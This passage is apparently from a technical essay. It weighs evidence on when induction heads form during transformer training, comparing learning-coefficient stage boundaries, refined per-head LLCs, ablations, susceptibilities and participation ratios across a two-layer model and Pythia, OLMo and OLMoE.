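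The earlier version attributes the small rise in previous-token attention during LM2 to second-layer heads, while the later version attributes it to first-layer heads. The difference affects the dating because only first-layer heads could feed into an induction head in a two-layer model. If head 0:1 or 0:4 contributed to the rise, the onset of the previous-token score might fall in LM2, before the boundary at step 6,500, depending on how large the early rise was.

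If most of the ICL score's drop takes place within LM4, the drop's midpoint lies between steps 8,500 and 17,000, where the stage starts and ends. The opening boundary then comes before the midpoint and the closing boundary after it, and the two gaps add up to 8,500 steps. The stage assignments can't narrow this range further.

The scores are modest. Judging by the axes of the 2024 plots, the prefix-matching scores stay below 0.1 and the ICL score stays above −0.3, whereas Olsson and colleagues found an ICL score of −0.4. A prefix-matching score of 0.075 is still well above chance. The test sequences have 128 tokens and the second [A] falls in the second half, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put about 0.01 of it on the right token.

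A head with a low prefix-matching score can still contribute a lot. When Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attended to the first token and exact matches, he recovered about 65 percent of the difference in loss. Adding matches on the previous two tokens recovered another 10 percent. The rest of the head's effect depended on attention that these rules leave out, and a score based on single-token matches may not reflect it. Ablating heads 1:6 and 1:7 at every checkpoint would measure their whole effect and show whether it grows on the same schedule as their prefix-matching scores.

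### Onset or completion

In the 2024 version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues described stage boundaries as milestones at which certain structures and behaviours finish forming. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the accompanying post, describes them the same way. The end of LM1 fits this description, since the model has by then learned two-token statistics about as well as it ever will.

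The boundaries around LM3, at steps 6,500 and 8,500, fit less well as completion dates. The previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit, are only starting to form at step 6,500, and their scores keep rising well after step 8,500. Step 6,500 is closer to the onset of the circuit's first half, and step 8,500 is closer to the onset of its second half. Only step 17,000 could mark the circuit's completion.

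The 2024 version also checks the boundaries with a different kind of geometry. Hoogland and colleagues record the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at many checkpoints, so that training becomes a path through a space of predictions. They then use principal component analysis to reduce this path to its three main directions of variation, which account for 78 percent of the variance in this run. They look for places where the path bends as if it were circling a fixed point, and accept one only if the bend occurs at the same time and around the same point in all three two-dimensional views.

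They found two such places, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, which are 500 steps after the end of LM2 and 700 steps after the end of LM4. The agreement is useful because this method doesn't perturb the weights, so it doesn't share the errors of the LLC sampler. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* interprets the two points as the model learning word completion and then the induction mechanism.

No matching point appeared near step 8,500, the boundary closest to the onset of the induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues required agreement between views because a random walk can also produce such bends. They left the method out of the 2025 version, which defines its stages from the LLC alone.

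### The unexplained drop in LM3

LM3 is the only stage of this run in which the LLC falls. The change is hard to see in the loss, which falls by an average of 0.43 nats per doubling of the step count in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the LLC may come from an interaction between heads, and leave the explanation to future work. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* calls the fall "mysterious". A falling LLC normally suggests that the model has become simpler, which could happen in a few ways while the first half of the circuit is forming.

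One possibility is that the model drops connections it no longer needs. The second-layer heads at first compose with many first-layer heads, and later mainly with the previous-token heads. With fewer connections that matter, perturbations should raise the loss in fewer directions. This explanation requires much of the drop in the other K-composition scores to occur between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues place the drop only in "later stages", so testing the explanation would require a closer comparison of the curves.

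Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is too slow to remove such connections in LM3 by itself. With the learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.05 used in this run, a weight that receives no other updates would shrink over the 2,000 steps of LM3 by a factor of

$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.05)^{2000} \approx 0.90.$$

Training on the loss would have to do most of the pruning, or the pruning would have to have begun well before LM3.

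Small transformers that sort lists of numbers offer a clearer example of falling complexity. In a one-layer, attention-only model with two heads, the LLC starts to fall around step 1,000, when the heads begin to divide the vocabulary between them. This is arguably a simpler solution than having both heads handle every number. When the training data contain noise, the heads don't divide the vocabulary this way and the LLC doesn't drop.

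Head specialization can't fully explain the LLC drop even in the sorting models, because a model with a single head also shows a drop, though a weaker one, and has no second head to share the work with. The size of the drop also doesn't track the degree of specialization across variants of the model. In the one-head model, the LLC falls long after the model has learned to sort perfectly, so the change looks like a simplification of a solution that already works, whereas in LM3 it falls while the loss is still falling and the circuit has barely started to work.

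The linear-regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues went through two stages in which the LLC dropped much more, by 12.3 and 44.1. In those stages, many of its layer-normalization weights, which rescale the residual stream before it enters other components, went to zero. Once such a weight is zero, some later weights no longer affect the output, which would lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues propose this as a partial explanation for the drops in the regression model. They report no comparable weight collapse in the language model.

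All these explanations require that degeneracy really increased, but the sampler's response to a growing gradient could also explain a drop this large. The previous-token heads are the most visible change during LM3, but there is no direct evidence so far that they cause the LLC to fall.

### A model without an induction circuit

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on the same kind of text. One-layer models have no induction heads, according to an earlier article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, so this model can serve as a control. A boundary that appears in both models can't depend on the induction circuit.

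The boundary at step 900 appears in both the one-layer and two-layer models. At that checkpoint, the one-layer model's predictions also came closest to two-token statistics, its loss began to depend on the positional embedding, and its n-gram scores suddenly improved. K-composition starts near the same step in the two-layer model, but the boundary would evidently be there without it. It is therefore safer to say that the heads begin to compose at a boundary with another cause than to treat the boundary as a sign that the circuit has started to form.

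The LLC also falls in the one-layer model, between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this closely, but they note that, as in LM3, the fall comes shortly before a noticeable bump in the loss. A drop of this kind can therefore occur without an induction circuit. Such drops may happen before a model learns a new way of using its context, whether through positions or through induction. Two examples are too few to establish that, especially since the two-layer model has no such drop before step 900.

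Part of that difference could come from the sampler settings. Hoogland and colleagues used a localization strength of 300 for the one-layer model and 100 for the two-layer model, at the same temperature. In the quadratic approximation, a direction contributes half of its full amount to the estimate at a curvature of 13.8 in the one-layer model and 4.6 in the two-layer model. Using the same settings for both models would make the control more convincing.

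Hoogland and colleagues don't discuss the one-layer curve after step 6,500 in their comparison, though that period would be the most informative. If the curve also turned near steps 6,500 and 8,500, LM3 would probably be unrelated to the induction circuit, whereas a smooth rise there would make the case for a connection much stronger.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the stages "roughly coincided" with significant changes in the model's structure and behaviour. However, the stages cover the entire run, so any change will fall inside one of them. As a baseline, the following table gives the probability that a randomly placed event would land in each stage. In the last column, events are distributed evenly over the logarithm of the step number, starting from step 100.

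| Stage | Share of linear time | Share of log time |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 2% | 35% |
| LM2 | 11% | 32% |
| LM3 | 4% | 4% |
| LM4 | 17% | 11% |
| LM5 | 66% | 17% |

The log-time shares depend on the starting point. LM4 would cover 8 percent instead of 11 if we measured from step 10, the first saved checkpoint after initialization. Log time is probably the fairer choice, because most of the learning happens early and Hoogland and colleagues used it to find the boundaries.

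An event at a random time would fall in LM3 only 4 percent of the time on either scale, so the start of the previous-token rise there is the most informative match for the circuit, provided that the small rise in LM2 doesn't count as the start. The prefix-matching rise in LM4 is a less surprising match. The ICL drop adds little further evidence, because both measures follow the same event if induction heads produce most of the gain from context, as they did in similar small models.

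Multiplying 4 percent by 11 percent gives odds of about 1 in 200 for the two halves of the circuit, but this is too generous to the stages. Nobody predicted in advance that the previous-token heads would start to form in LM3 and the induction heads in LM4. Had they started in LM2 and LM3 instead, one could have told an equally good story about a stage for each half. The more relevant probability is that two independent, randomly placed events fall in different stages:

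$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \approx 0.73 \quad \text{in log time},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of stage $i$. In linear time it is about 0.52. The fact that each half of the circuit gets its own stage is therefore weak evidence, although the narrowness of LM3 makes the actual match somewhat better than that.

Matching a stage boundary is a stricter test than falling within a stage, because a boundary covers a much smaller part of training. The steps within 10 percent of the boundary at step 900 cover about 3 percent of log time. Two-token statistics, the positional embedding and the n-gram scores all change close to that step in both the one-layer and the two-layer model. These changes count as fewer than three independent matches, because a model has to use position to get beyond two-token statistics. They are still much better evidence that LLC plateaus can mark real changes than any result involving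 the induction circuit. Applying the same test to the circuit would require identifying the step at which each of its scores begins to change.

The LLC and the ICL score are also not fully independent measurements. The fall in loss accounts for the whole LLC rise in LM4, and better predictions of late tokens contribute to that fall, so this stage should overlap somewhat with the drop in the ICL score. This objection does not apply to LM3, where the LLC falls.

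Hoogland and colleagues' best reply is that they didn't rely on a single match. Several measures of structure and behaviour changed in an order that makes sense, and the same LLC stages appeared in all five training runs. They describe the evidence as suggestive and leave the question of a causal connection to later work. The lack of significant change in LM5 also fits their account, although most learning should be over by then wherever the boundaries lie.

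The LLC stages recur in five runs, but so far only one run provides evidence that they agree with the induction circuit. For the other four seeds, Hoogland and colleagues published only the loss and the LLC, with no previous-token, prefix-matching or ICL scores.

The missing scores would allow a much better test than another run with the same timing. Suppose the boundary at step 8,500 came at 8,000 in one seed and at 9,200 in another. If the induction heads began to form correspondingly earlier and later, the match would be unlikely to be chance. If their onset didn't change or moved independently, the boundary would probably mark something else. Each additional run took about 1.5 hours of training and 2 hours of LLC estimation on Google's TPU chips, and computing attention scores at saved checkpoints requires no further training.

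## Refined learning coefficients compared with ablation, head by head

The stage boundaries come from an LLC of all the weights, so they don't show which heads were changing. For the same training run, Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each attention head and ablated the heads throughout training. This gives the most direct comparison available between dating a head's formation by its LLC and dating it by ablation.

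### Choosing the weights and the data

Let $V$ be the weights of one component, such as a head, with current values $v^*$, and let $u^*$ be the current values of all the other weights. The refined LLC uses the same estimator as before with two changes. The sampler moves only the weights in $V$, and the loss $\ell'$ is the loss on a data distribution $q'$ of the researcher's choice:

$$\hat\lambda(V, q') = n\beta\Big[\text{average of } \ell'(u^*, v) \text{ over sampled } v \;-\; \ell'(u^*, v^*)\Big].$$

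Sampling only one component's weights on the training data gives its weight-refined LLC. Sampling all the weights on other data gives a data-refined LLC. Researchers can also combine the two, such as by sampling one head's weights on GitHub code. Wang and colleagues ran 4 chains of 200 steps, with an $n\beta$ of 30 and a localization strength of 200. With these settings, a direction contributes half its full amount to the LLC estimate at a curvature of 6.7, compared with 4.6 for the stage curves.

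A head in this model has about 33,000 weights, so its exact refined LLC could be as high as about 16,000, but the plotted estimates stay below 100. As with the whole model, it is safer to read them as a measure of damage than as a count. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee the absolute values but believe the estimates rank the heads correctly. Among what they call multigram heads, which mainly store common token sequences, the final estimate rose with the number of sequences stored ($r^2$ of 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second). When the researchers clustered the second-layer heads by their curves over training, using no information about attention patterns, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, separated from the other six.

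A head's refined LLC still depends on the rest of the model. Suppose a previous-token head has ability $p$, an induction head has ability $q$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-pq)^2$. If the sampler varies only $q$, the curvature is $p^2$, so the induction head's estimate can change because the previous-token head has improved, even if $q$ stays the same. Like knock-out ablation, the refined LLC dates a head's contribution to a working circuit, but can't show when the head would have been able to contribute if the other heads in the circuit had been better.

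### Two induction heads, several thousand steps apart

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly the same refined LLC on the Pile. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to matter more on GitHub data and multigram heads to matter less. The estimates on GitHub data matched this expectation, and the value for 1:6 was clearly higher than for 1:7.

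On the GitHub curves, head 1:6 also reaches both its inflection point (where the curve is steepest) and its peak several thousand steps later than head 1:7.

To date the two induction heads by function, Wang and colleagues computed the ICL score over training with one of them mean-ablated. Ablating 1:7 shows how much the model gains from context with 1:6 as its only induction head, and ablating 1:6 does the same for 1:7. This largely avoids the redundancy problem, although the other six second-layer heads stay active and may produce some of the remaining gain.

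The ablations gave the same order as the geometry, with 1:7 several thousand steps ahead of 1:6. With 1:7 ablated, the ICL score dropped at about the time the refined LLC of 1:6 peaked, and the same held with the heads swapped. Wang and colleagues then sampled the weights of both heads together. According to the figure's caption, this joint curve peaked at the end of the drop in the ICL score without ablation. The main text says only that the peak coincides with the ICL score, not whether it matches the middle or the end of the drop.

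Wang and colleagues judged these matches by eye on a logarithmic time axis and report no step numbers or error. On a panel 5 centimetres wide that runs from step 100 to step 50,000, one millimetre corresponds to a 13 percent change in the step number, or about 1,300 steps at step 10,000. A gap of several thousand steps between two heads is easy to see at this scale, but a lead or lag of 1,000 steps between a head's peak and its ICL drop is not. A peak that "coincides" with a drop could therefore be a thousand steps or more away from it.

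Wang and colleagues plotted the refined LLC on both the Pile and GitHub, but claim the match only for GitHub, which separates these two heads best. Having several datasets and several turning points per curve gives more chances to find a match than the final figure shows.

### Inflection points and peaks

If the matches are real, the peak of a refined LLC is a late date. A simple calculation suggests why. The estimate rises as long as the checkpoint's loss falls faster than the average loss of the perturbed models. Suppose the checkpoint's loss on code falls along the illustrative logistic curve $f(t)$, with its midpoint at step 12,000. Suppose also that the perturbed models improve half as much and 4,000 steps later, as the head becomes more robust. The refined LLC then changes in proportion to

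$$f(t) - \tfrac{1}{2} f(t - 4{,}000),$$

which rises fastest at about step 11,900 and peaks at about step 14,500. The inflection point is therefore close to the midpoint of the change and the peak is close to its completion. If the head never became more robust, the curve would level off without a peak.

The next table compares the illustrative ICL drop with these two dates and with the whole-model boundary at step 8,500, which is the only real measurement among them.

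| Geometric date | Step | Onset (9,800) | Midpoint (12,000) | Completion (14,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the whole-model LLC | 8,500 | leads by 1,300 | leads by 3,500 | leads by 5,700 |
| Inflection point of the refined LLC | 11,900 | lags by 2,100 | leads by 100 | leads by 2,300 |
| Peak of the refined LLC | 14,500 | lags by 4,700 | lags by 2,500 | lags by 300 |

The whole-model boundary can therefore come before the ICL drop and the refined peak at its end without contradiction. An LLC curve starts to rise at a minimum, such as the one at step 8,500, and stops rising at a peak. Wang and colleagues treat the flat points of an LLC curve as completion dates, which fits the induction heads' peaks better than it fits that minimum.

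As with the whole-model LLC, part of the agreement is built in, because the same fall in loss affects both the refined LLC and the ICL score. However, this can't explain the gap between the two heads. The checkpoint's own loss on GitHub data is the same whichever head the sampler perturbs, so it cancels when we compare them:

$$\hat\lambda_{1:6} - \hat\lambda_{1:7} = n\beta\,\big(\bar\ell'_{1:6} - \bar\ell'_{1:7}\big),$$

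where $\bar\ell'_h$ is the average loss when the sampler perturbs head $h$. The staggered curves must come from differences in how much damage the perturbations do to each head. Nor can the formation of the previous-token heads explain the gap, unless 1:6 and 1:7 depend on different ones. The order of the two heads is therefore better evidence that refined LLCs can date a head than the match between any single peak and its ICL drop.

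### Ablation costs over training

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the loss increases when they ablate each head alone, using zero, mean and resample ablation. For head 1:7, this increase clearly grows during LM4. For head 1:6, the ablation curve is harder to distinguish from those of the multigram heads, although the head's refined LLC is distinctive. Redundancy may partly explain this, since 1:7 was already working when 1:6 formed.

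The previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 begin to attend to the previous token in LM3, but ablating them becomes more harmful in LM4, as one would expect if the effects of the circuit's two halves multiply. The first half of the circuit therefore has two functional dates, one before the boundary at step 8,500, when attention starts to change, and one after it, when the harm from ablation rises.

More detailed analysis of the ablations supports the later date. Wang and colleagues searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss increased most when they ablated a head, then classified the patterns in which those tokens occurred. At step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads still helped predict simple stored sequences. By step 50,000 they had their final roles. The comparison covers only two checkpoints, so it can't show when the roles changed.

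The three kinds of ablation mostly gave curves of the same shape. One exception was head 1:3. The effect of zero-ablating it has a local peak near step 6,500, at the boundary between LM2 and LM3, but the other two methods show no such peak. A researcher who used only zero ablation might have counted this peak as a functional change at a stage boundary.

Refined LLCs and ablation are related measures. Wang and colleagues note that the LLC can be seen as a kind of ablation, since it measures how much perturbing the weights raises the loss. Ranking the heads by the final effect of resample ablation also gave a very similar order to ranking them by final refined LLC. However, ablation replaces a head's output, while the LLC sampler makes moderate changes to the head's weights and leaves the rest of its computation in place.

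A third measure, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions), casts some doubt on the order of the two induction heads. Wang and colleagues estimated it for each head on the Pile, and head 1:7 stood out for its later peak. Head 1:6 had two peaks, and they could not tell whether the second was real or an artefact of the unstable estimate. The trace gives a few very steep directions much more influence than the LLC does, so the two measures need not peak together. The corresponding GitHub curves would have been the fairest comparison, but they were too noisy to interpret.

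For the whole model, the Hessian trace shows the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at step 6,500. It doesn't use the LLC sampler, so it independently supports the boundary closest to when the induction heads start forming.

### When first-layer heads start to serve a bracket-matching head

Wang and colleagues made another timing comparison on heads that have little to do with induction. They replaced the data with a one-layer transformer's predictions, and the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two-layer model's predictions differ from those of the one-layer model. A one-layer model can learn only fairly simple sequences, so a head's refined LLC on that model's predictions indicates how much the head contributes to predicting such sequences.

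During LM3, this refined LLC began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and to rise for second-layer heads. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that the first-layer heads were losing some of their stored sequences and starting to pass information to the second layer. If so, ablating the first-layer heads should begin to impair the second-layer heads that use their output.

They tested this on head 1:5, which closes brackets and quotation marks. On artificial sentences with parentheses, they mean-ablated the first-layer multigram heads and saved the resulting output of 1:5. They then ran the model again with all heads intact, but replaced 1:5's output with the saved one. This is a form of path patching, because the first-layer ablation can affect the prediction only through 1:5.

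In sentences with a quotation nested inside the parentheses, the patch began to increase the loss when Wang and colleagues had predicted. In sentences without nesting, it also harmed predictions during LM4, but had little effect by the end of LM5. The brackets without nesting were meant as a contrast, since 1:5 should be able to match them without help. The temporary harm suggests that 1:5 at first depended on the first layer more broadly, and only later just for nested brackets.

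This result has an advantage over most of the matches in the language model, because the refined LLCs suggested a change of role before the patching experiment tested for it. Still, predicting a change around the end of LM3 is not very precise when the next stage lasts 8,500 steps, and Wang and colleagues don't say at which step the patching effect starts.

K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and began to rise in LM4, after the refined LLCs had started to change in LM3. In this circuit, the refined LLCs therefore seem to change before K-composition rises. In the induction circuit, K-composition gives the earliest date of all, so neither order can be a general rule, even within a single model.

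### Other sampler settings and other seeds

The data-refined curves for the whole model give some idea of how far the stage boundaries move when the sampler's settings change. Wang and colleagues estimated these curves on several kinds of text, including children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, foreign languages and code. Except on code, the curves look much like the original LLC curve shifted up or down. The small fall in LM3 is less stable. It flattens out on many datasets, and on the others it runs from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500.

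Wang and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to a higher $n\beta$. The localization strength also differed, at 200 instead of 100, so their effects can't be separated here. Switching between settings that both studies considered reasonable moved one boundary by 1,000 steps and the other by 500. Any claim that the start of LM3 leads or lags the previous-token score needs a margin at least that large.

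They also trained three more models, identical except for the random seed, and report that some runs have no LM3. Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 in all five of their runs, so the dip may depend on the sampler settings as well as the seed. The refined LLCs of the multigram heads still fell after LM2 in every run.

This suggests an explanation for the drop in LM3. If the multigram heads lose stored sequences at this point, the whole-model LLC could fall whenever those heads lose more complexity than the rest of the model gains. The dip would then appear in only some runs, and it would mark the decline of an earlier way of predicting text rather than the formation of previous-token heads. This remains a hypothesis because the refined LLCs don't add up to the whole-model LLC. Perturbing two heads together can do more or less damage than perturbing them separately.

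Staggered formation is not universal either. Two of the four runs developed only one induction head, and Wang and colleagues report the comparison with ablated ICL scores for only one of the two runs that developed a pair. The runs with a single head need no ablation to separate two contributions, so one could compare the peak of the head's refined LLC directly with the ordinary ICL drop. These runs already have refined LLC curves and lack only the ICL scores.

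### Susceptibilities over training

The comparison between the Pile and GitHub changes the data all at once, whereas susceptibilities concern very small changes. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked susceptibilities over the same training run as the stage boundaries. For a component $V$ and one possible next token in a given context, the susceptibility is approximately

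$$\chi \approx \frac{\hat\lambda(V, q_\delta) - \hat\lambda(V, q)}{\delta},$$

apart from a factor of $n\beta$. Here $q$ is the training distribution, and $q_\delta$ is the same distribution with the probability of that token raised by $\delta$. A negative value means that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive value means that it works against it.

Each head's susceptibilities were averaged over tokens that complete a repeated pair, excluding pairs that are common in ordinary text. In both layers, the averages were small and negative until about step 2,000. They then increased, slowly at first and then rapidly from some point before step 10,000.

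In the same work, K-composition between the previous-token heads and the induction heads also grows gradually from about step 2,000, and its slope changes near step 8,500. Most of the change in the prefix-matching and ICL scores happens in LM4. The susceptibilities therefore start to change about 6,500 steps before the boundary at step 8,500, but their rapid phase begins much closer to it. They lead that boundary if dated from the start of their rise, and roughly coincide with it if dated from the rapid phase.

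The early rise could come from heads outside the induction circuit. By the sign convention, an increase means that a head helps less with repeated pairs or works against them more, and heads outside the circuit tend to do the latter. The averages therefore probably reflect heads across the model taking on different roles, as well as the formation of 1:6 and 1:7. They also come from perturbing weights with the same kind of sampler, so they are another geometric measure and can't date the circuit by its function.

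Wang, Baker and colleagues also used each token's susceptibilities for all 16 heads as its coordinates, and plotted the tokens with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together in fewer dimensions. Repeated pairs had not separated from other tokens at step 9,000 but had clearly separated by step 17,500. Over the same interval, the share of these tokens' variance along the second principal component, a direction strongly influenced by the induction circuit, rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent. This second measurement is a useful check on the maps because UMAP can distort distances. However, the maps cover only four checkpoints, so the separation could have happened at any point in those 8,500 steps.

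Three more seeds gave susceptibility curves of similar shape, and the curves for induction patterns in the second layer were particularly regular. *Embryology of a Language Model* uses the same checkpoints for every seed, although the stage boundaries differ slightly between seeds, and does not date the rapid phase separately for each one. The curves therefore show that development follows a similar course across seeds, but not whether the rapid phase comes earlier in runs with an earlier stage boundary.

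## Timing evidence from larger models and other tasks

No published study seems to have measured both LLC curves and head ablations for induction heads on the same checkpoints of a larger model, such as one of the Pythia models. Wang and colleagues' two-layer model, with 3.4 million weights, appears to be the only language model with both. Part of the problem is the LLC sampler, which Ji and colleagues had trouble localizing in Pythia-1B. The evidence from larger models therefore consists of functional dates and two signals that resemble a geometric date but don't come from the LLC.

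The closer of the two signals comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, who retrained Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They sample weights around each checkpoint, much as one does for the LLC, and compute the Bayesian influence between two tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\ell_j(w)\big).$$

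The influence depends on whether the losses on two tokens rise and fall together, whereas the LLC uses the average loss. If a Bayesian posterior is split between an old and a new region in shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, the covariance of the two losses gains a term $\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two regions in the expected loss on token $i$. This term is largest at $\pi = 1/2$, so a peak in influence should mark the midpoint of a transition.

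In Pythia-14M, the induction score rose just before the influence signal did. A short lag is unsurprising if one dates the score from the start of its rise and the signal from its peak. The argument for a peak also assumes that the sampler visits both regions, but a chain held close to one checkpoint may not visit both.

### Gaps between public checkpoints

Lee and colleagues had good reason to retrain the model, since the public Pythia checkpoints double in step number up to step 512 and then come only every 1,000 steps, starting at step 1,000. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, also found this spacing too coarse and retrained the four smallest Pythia models. In their run of the 14-million-parameter model, the prefix-matching score rose between about steps 1,200 and 2,000, a period that would fit between two neighbouring public checkpoints.

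An LLC feature as brief as LM3 would be even easier to miss. LM3 ends at 1.3 times the step at which it starts, whereas the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 differ by a factor of almost 2. Comparing LLC stages with ablations in a Pythia model will probably require retraining it.

Other public models are worse for this purpose. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes after 2 billion tokens. OLMoE 1B-7B's first comes after 20 billion, when at least five of its heads already behave like induction heads.

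### A spectral signal in three larger models

Yongzhong Xu's preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* follows these two models and Pythia 1B through training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu reports 10 checkpoints per model but lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

The functional date is the first checkpoint at which a head's selectivity passes 50. Selectivity is the head's attention to the token it should copy, divided by its average attention to other positions, on random sequences of 256 tokens with one repeated pair. The functional date is therefore based on attention, similar to a date based on the prefix-matching score.

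The second signal is the participation ratio of a head's outputs. Xu records what the head writes at the second [A] in 2,000 sequences, stacks these vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

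It is the effective number of directions in which the head writes. A head that always writes the same vector has a ratio of 1, and a head that spreads its output equally over 20 directions has a ratio of 20. If one direction carries 90 percent and a second carries the rest, the ratio is about 1.4. (The name more often refers to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which would be about 1.2 here.)

The participation ratio is not an LLC, because computing it involves neither perturbing the weights nor measuring the loss. If a head wrote in many directions that later layers ignore, its participation ratio would be high even though changing its weights would hardly affect the loss. Xu found that the singular values of the heads' output weights did not predict induction selectivity well either.

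For all ten final induction heads that Xu sampled, the participation ratio was elevated at or before the checkpoint where selectivity passed 50. The clearest example is head 4:4 of Pythia 1B, the most selective induction head at the end of training. The table converts Xu's token counts to steps at about 2.1 million tokens per step.

| Step | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
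| 64 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 143,000 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu puts the lead at about a factor of 12, from step 256 to step 3,000. But the ratio rose somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the selectivity passed 50 between steps 512 and 3,000, so the true lead could be anywhere from a factor of 2 to a factor of 47. Two events that both fall between steps 512 and 3,000 can't be put in order.

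In a separate test in the same preprint, some head in Pythia 1B already had a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, so the first induction head formed between steps 512 and 1,000. Xu doesn't identify the head, so head 4:4 itself may have crossed the threshold later.

The order of the two signals for head 4:4 is reliable, but it may have little to do with induction. At step 256, when the participation ratio had already risen tenfold, the head attended less to the correct token than to other positions. By step 512 the ratio had fallen by half. The head was probably doing something else at first, such as attending to its own or a nearby token, which would also make its output vary between sequences. Xu accepts that the ratio indicates specialized computation in general and can't by itself identify induction heads.

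The lead is also partly due to how the terms are defined. Selectivity has a fixed threshold but "elevated" has none, so an early, partial rise in the ratio counts as elevated. In OLMoE, at least one of the final induction heads had passed the threshold by the first public checkpoint, so there is no earlier public checkpoint at which to look for a lead.

### When the circuit changes its heads

Xu next asked how early in training one could find the finished model's induction heads. This depends heavily on how many of them one wants to find.

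| Model | Final induction heads | Two-thirds of them found by | All of them found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens (2% of training) | 80 billion (27%) |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion (0.3%) | 3,048 billion (100%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 41 billion (0.8%) | 1,677 billion (33%) |

For OLMoE, "two-thirds" seems to mean two heads out of four. Pythia needed the fewest tokens, but the percentages make it look slowest because its training run was by far the shortest. The percentage of total training is therefore a poor way to date an event this early.

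These figures count only heads that survive to the end. When Xu tested every head afresh at each checkpoint, the circuit at formation was largely a different set of heads. The Jaccard overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

Similar overlaps can arise in different ways. No head dropped out in OLMo, so an overlap of 0.33 with a final circuit of three means that one head formed first and two joined later. In Pythia, three early heads dropped out and one joined, leaving two of six heads shared. Because the sets are so small, the overlap is sensitive to borderline cases, and it ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 as Xu varied the selectivity threshold from 30 to 100. But some changes were far from borderline. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest induction heads at formation, 7:15 and 6:1, fell from 165 and 156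 to 3 and 1.

Because of turnover among the heads, the circuit has two formation dates. The ability to copy appeared in Pythia 1B before step 1,000, but the heads responsible for it in the finished model were not all in place until 80 billion tokens, or step 38,000. A whole-model LLC doesn't depend on which heads do the copying, so its stage boundaries should be compared with the date the ability appeared. If one head gradually replaced another while the loss stayed the same, the whole-model LLC might barely change. The refined LLC of a single head should be compared with the date that head took on its function.

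Averages over heads also hide turnover. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* followed seven Pythia models over eight checkpoints, using the mean score of the top 2 percent of heads. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 and function-vector heads near step 16,000. The average induction score then levelled off or fell slightly, but it would look much the same if different heads had become the top scorers. The study in fact concludes that function-vector heads evolve from induction heads.

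Even in the two-layer model, one head becomes more important and then less so. Wang and colleagues report that ablating head 0:5, which attends to the current token, became more harmful from the end of LM2, was most harmful during LM4 and was less harmful after that.

### Heads that stop mattering and heads that stay in use

A head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to copying. To find out which heads did, Xu set the outputs of groups of heads to zero, at formation and at the end of training, and compared the effect with that of zeroing random heads in the same layers. The numbers are percentage-point changes in accuracy on the copying test.

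| Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early heads that lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: head 6:1 alone | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: head 10:2 alone | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The effect of removing a head depended on what the head had become. The three Pythia heads and OLMoE's 10:2 became attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Removing them at the end did no more harm than removing random heads. Heads 6:1 and 7:15 became duplicate-token heads, which attend from the current token to its earlier occurrence. In the Dursley example, such a head would attend from the second "urs" to the first. Removing 6:1 still did clear damage,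 although, judging by its attention pattern, it had left the circuit long before.

Xu regards finding the earlier occurrence of a token as a step within induction. OLMoE's head 3:15 further supports this view. It was a duplicate-token head throughout and never an induction head, but removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points. This doesn't quite fit the standard induction circuit, which doesn't need a duplicate-token head. OLMoE may have a second mechanism for induction, perhaps one that passes information through the queries.

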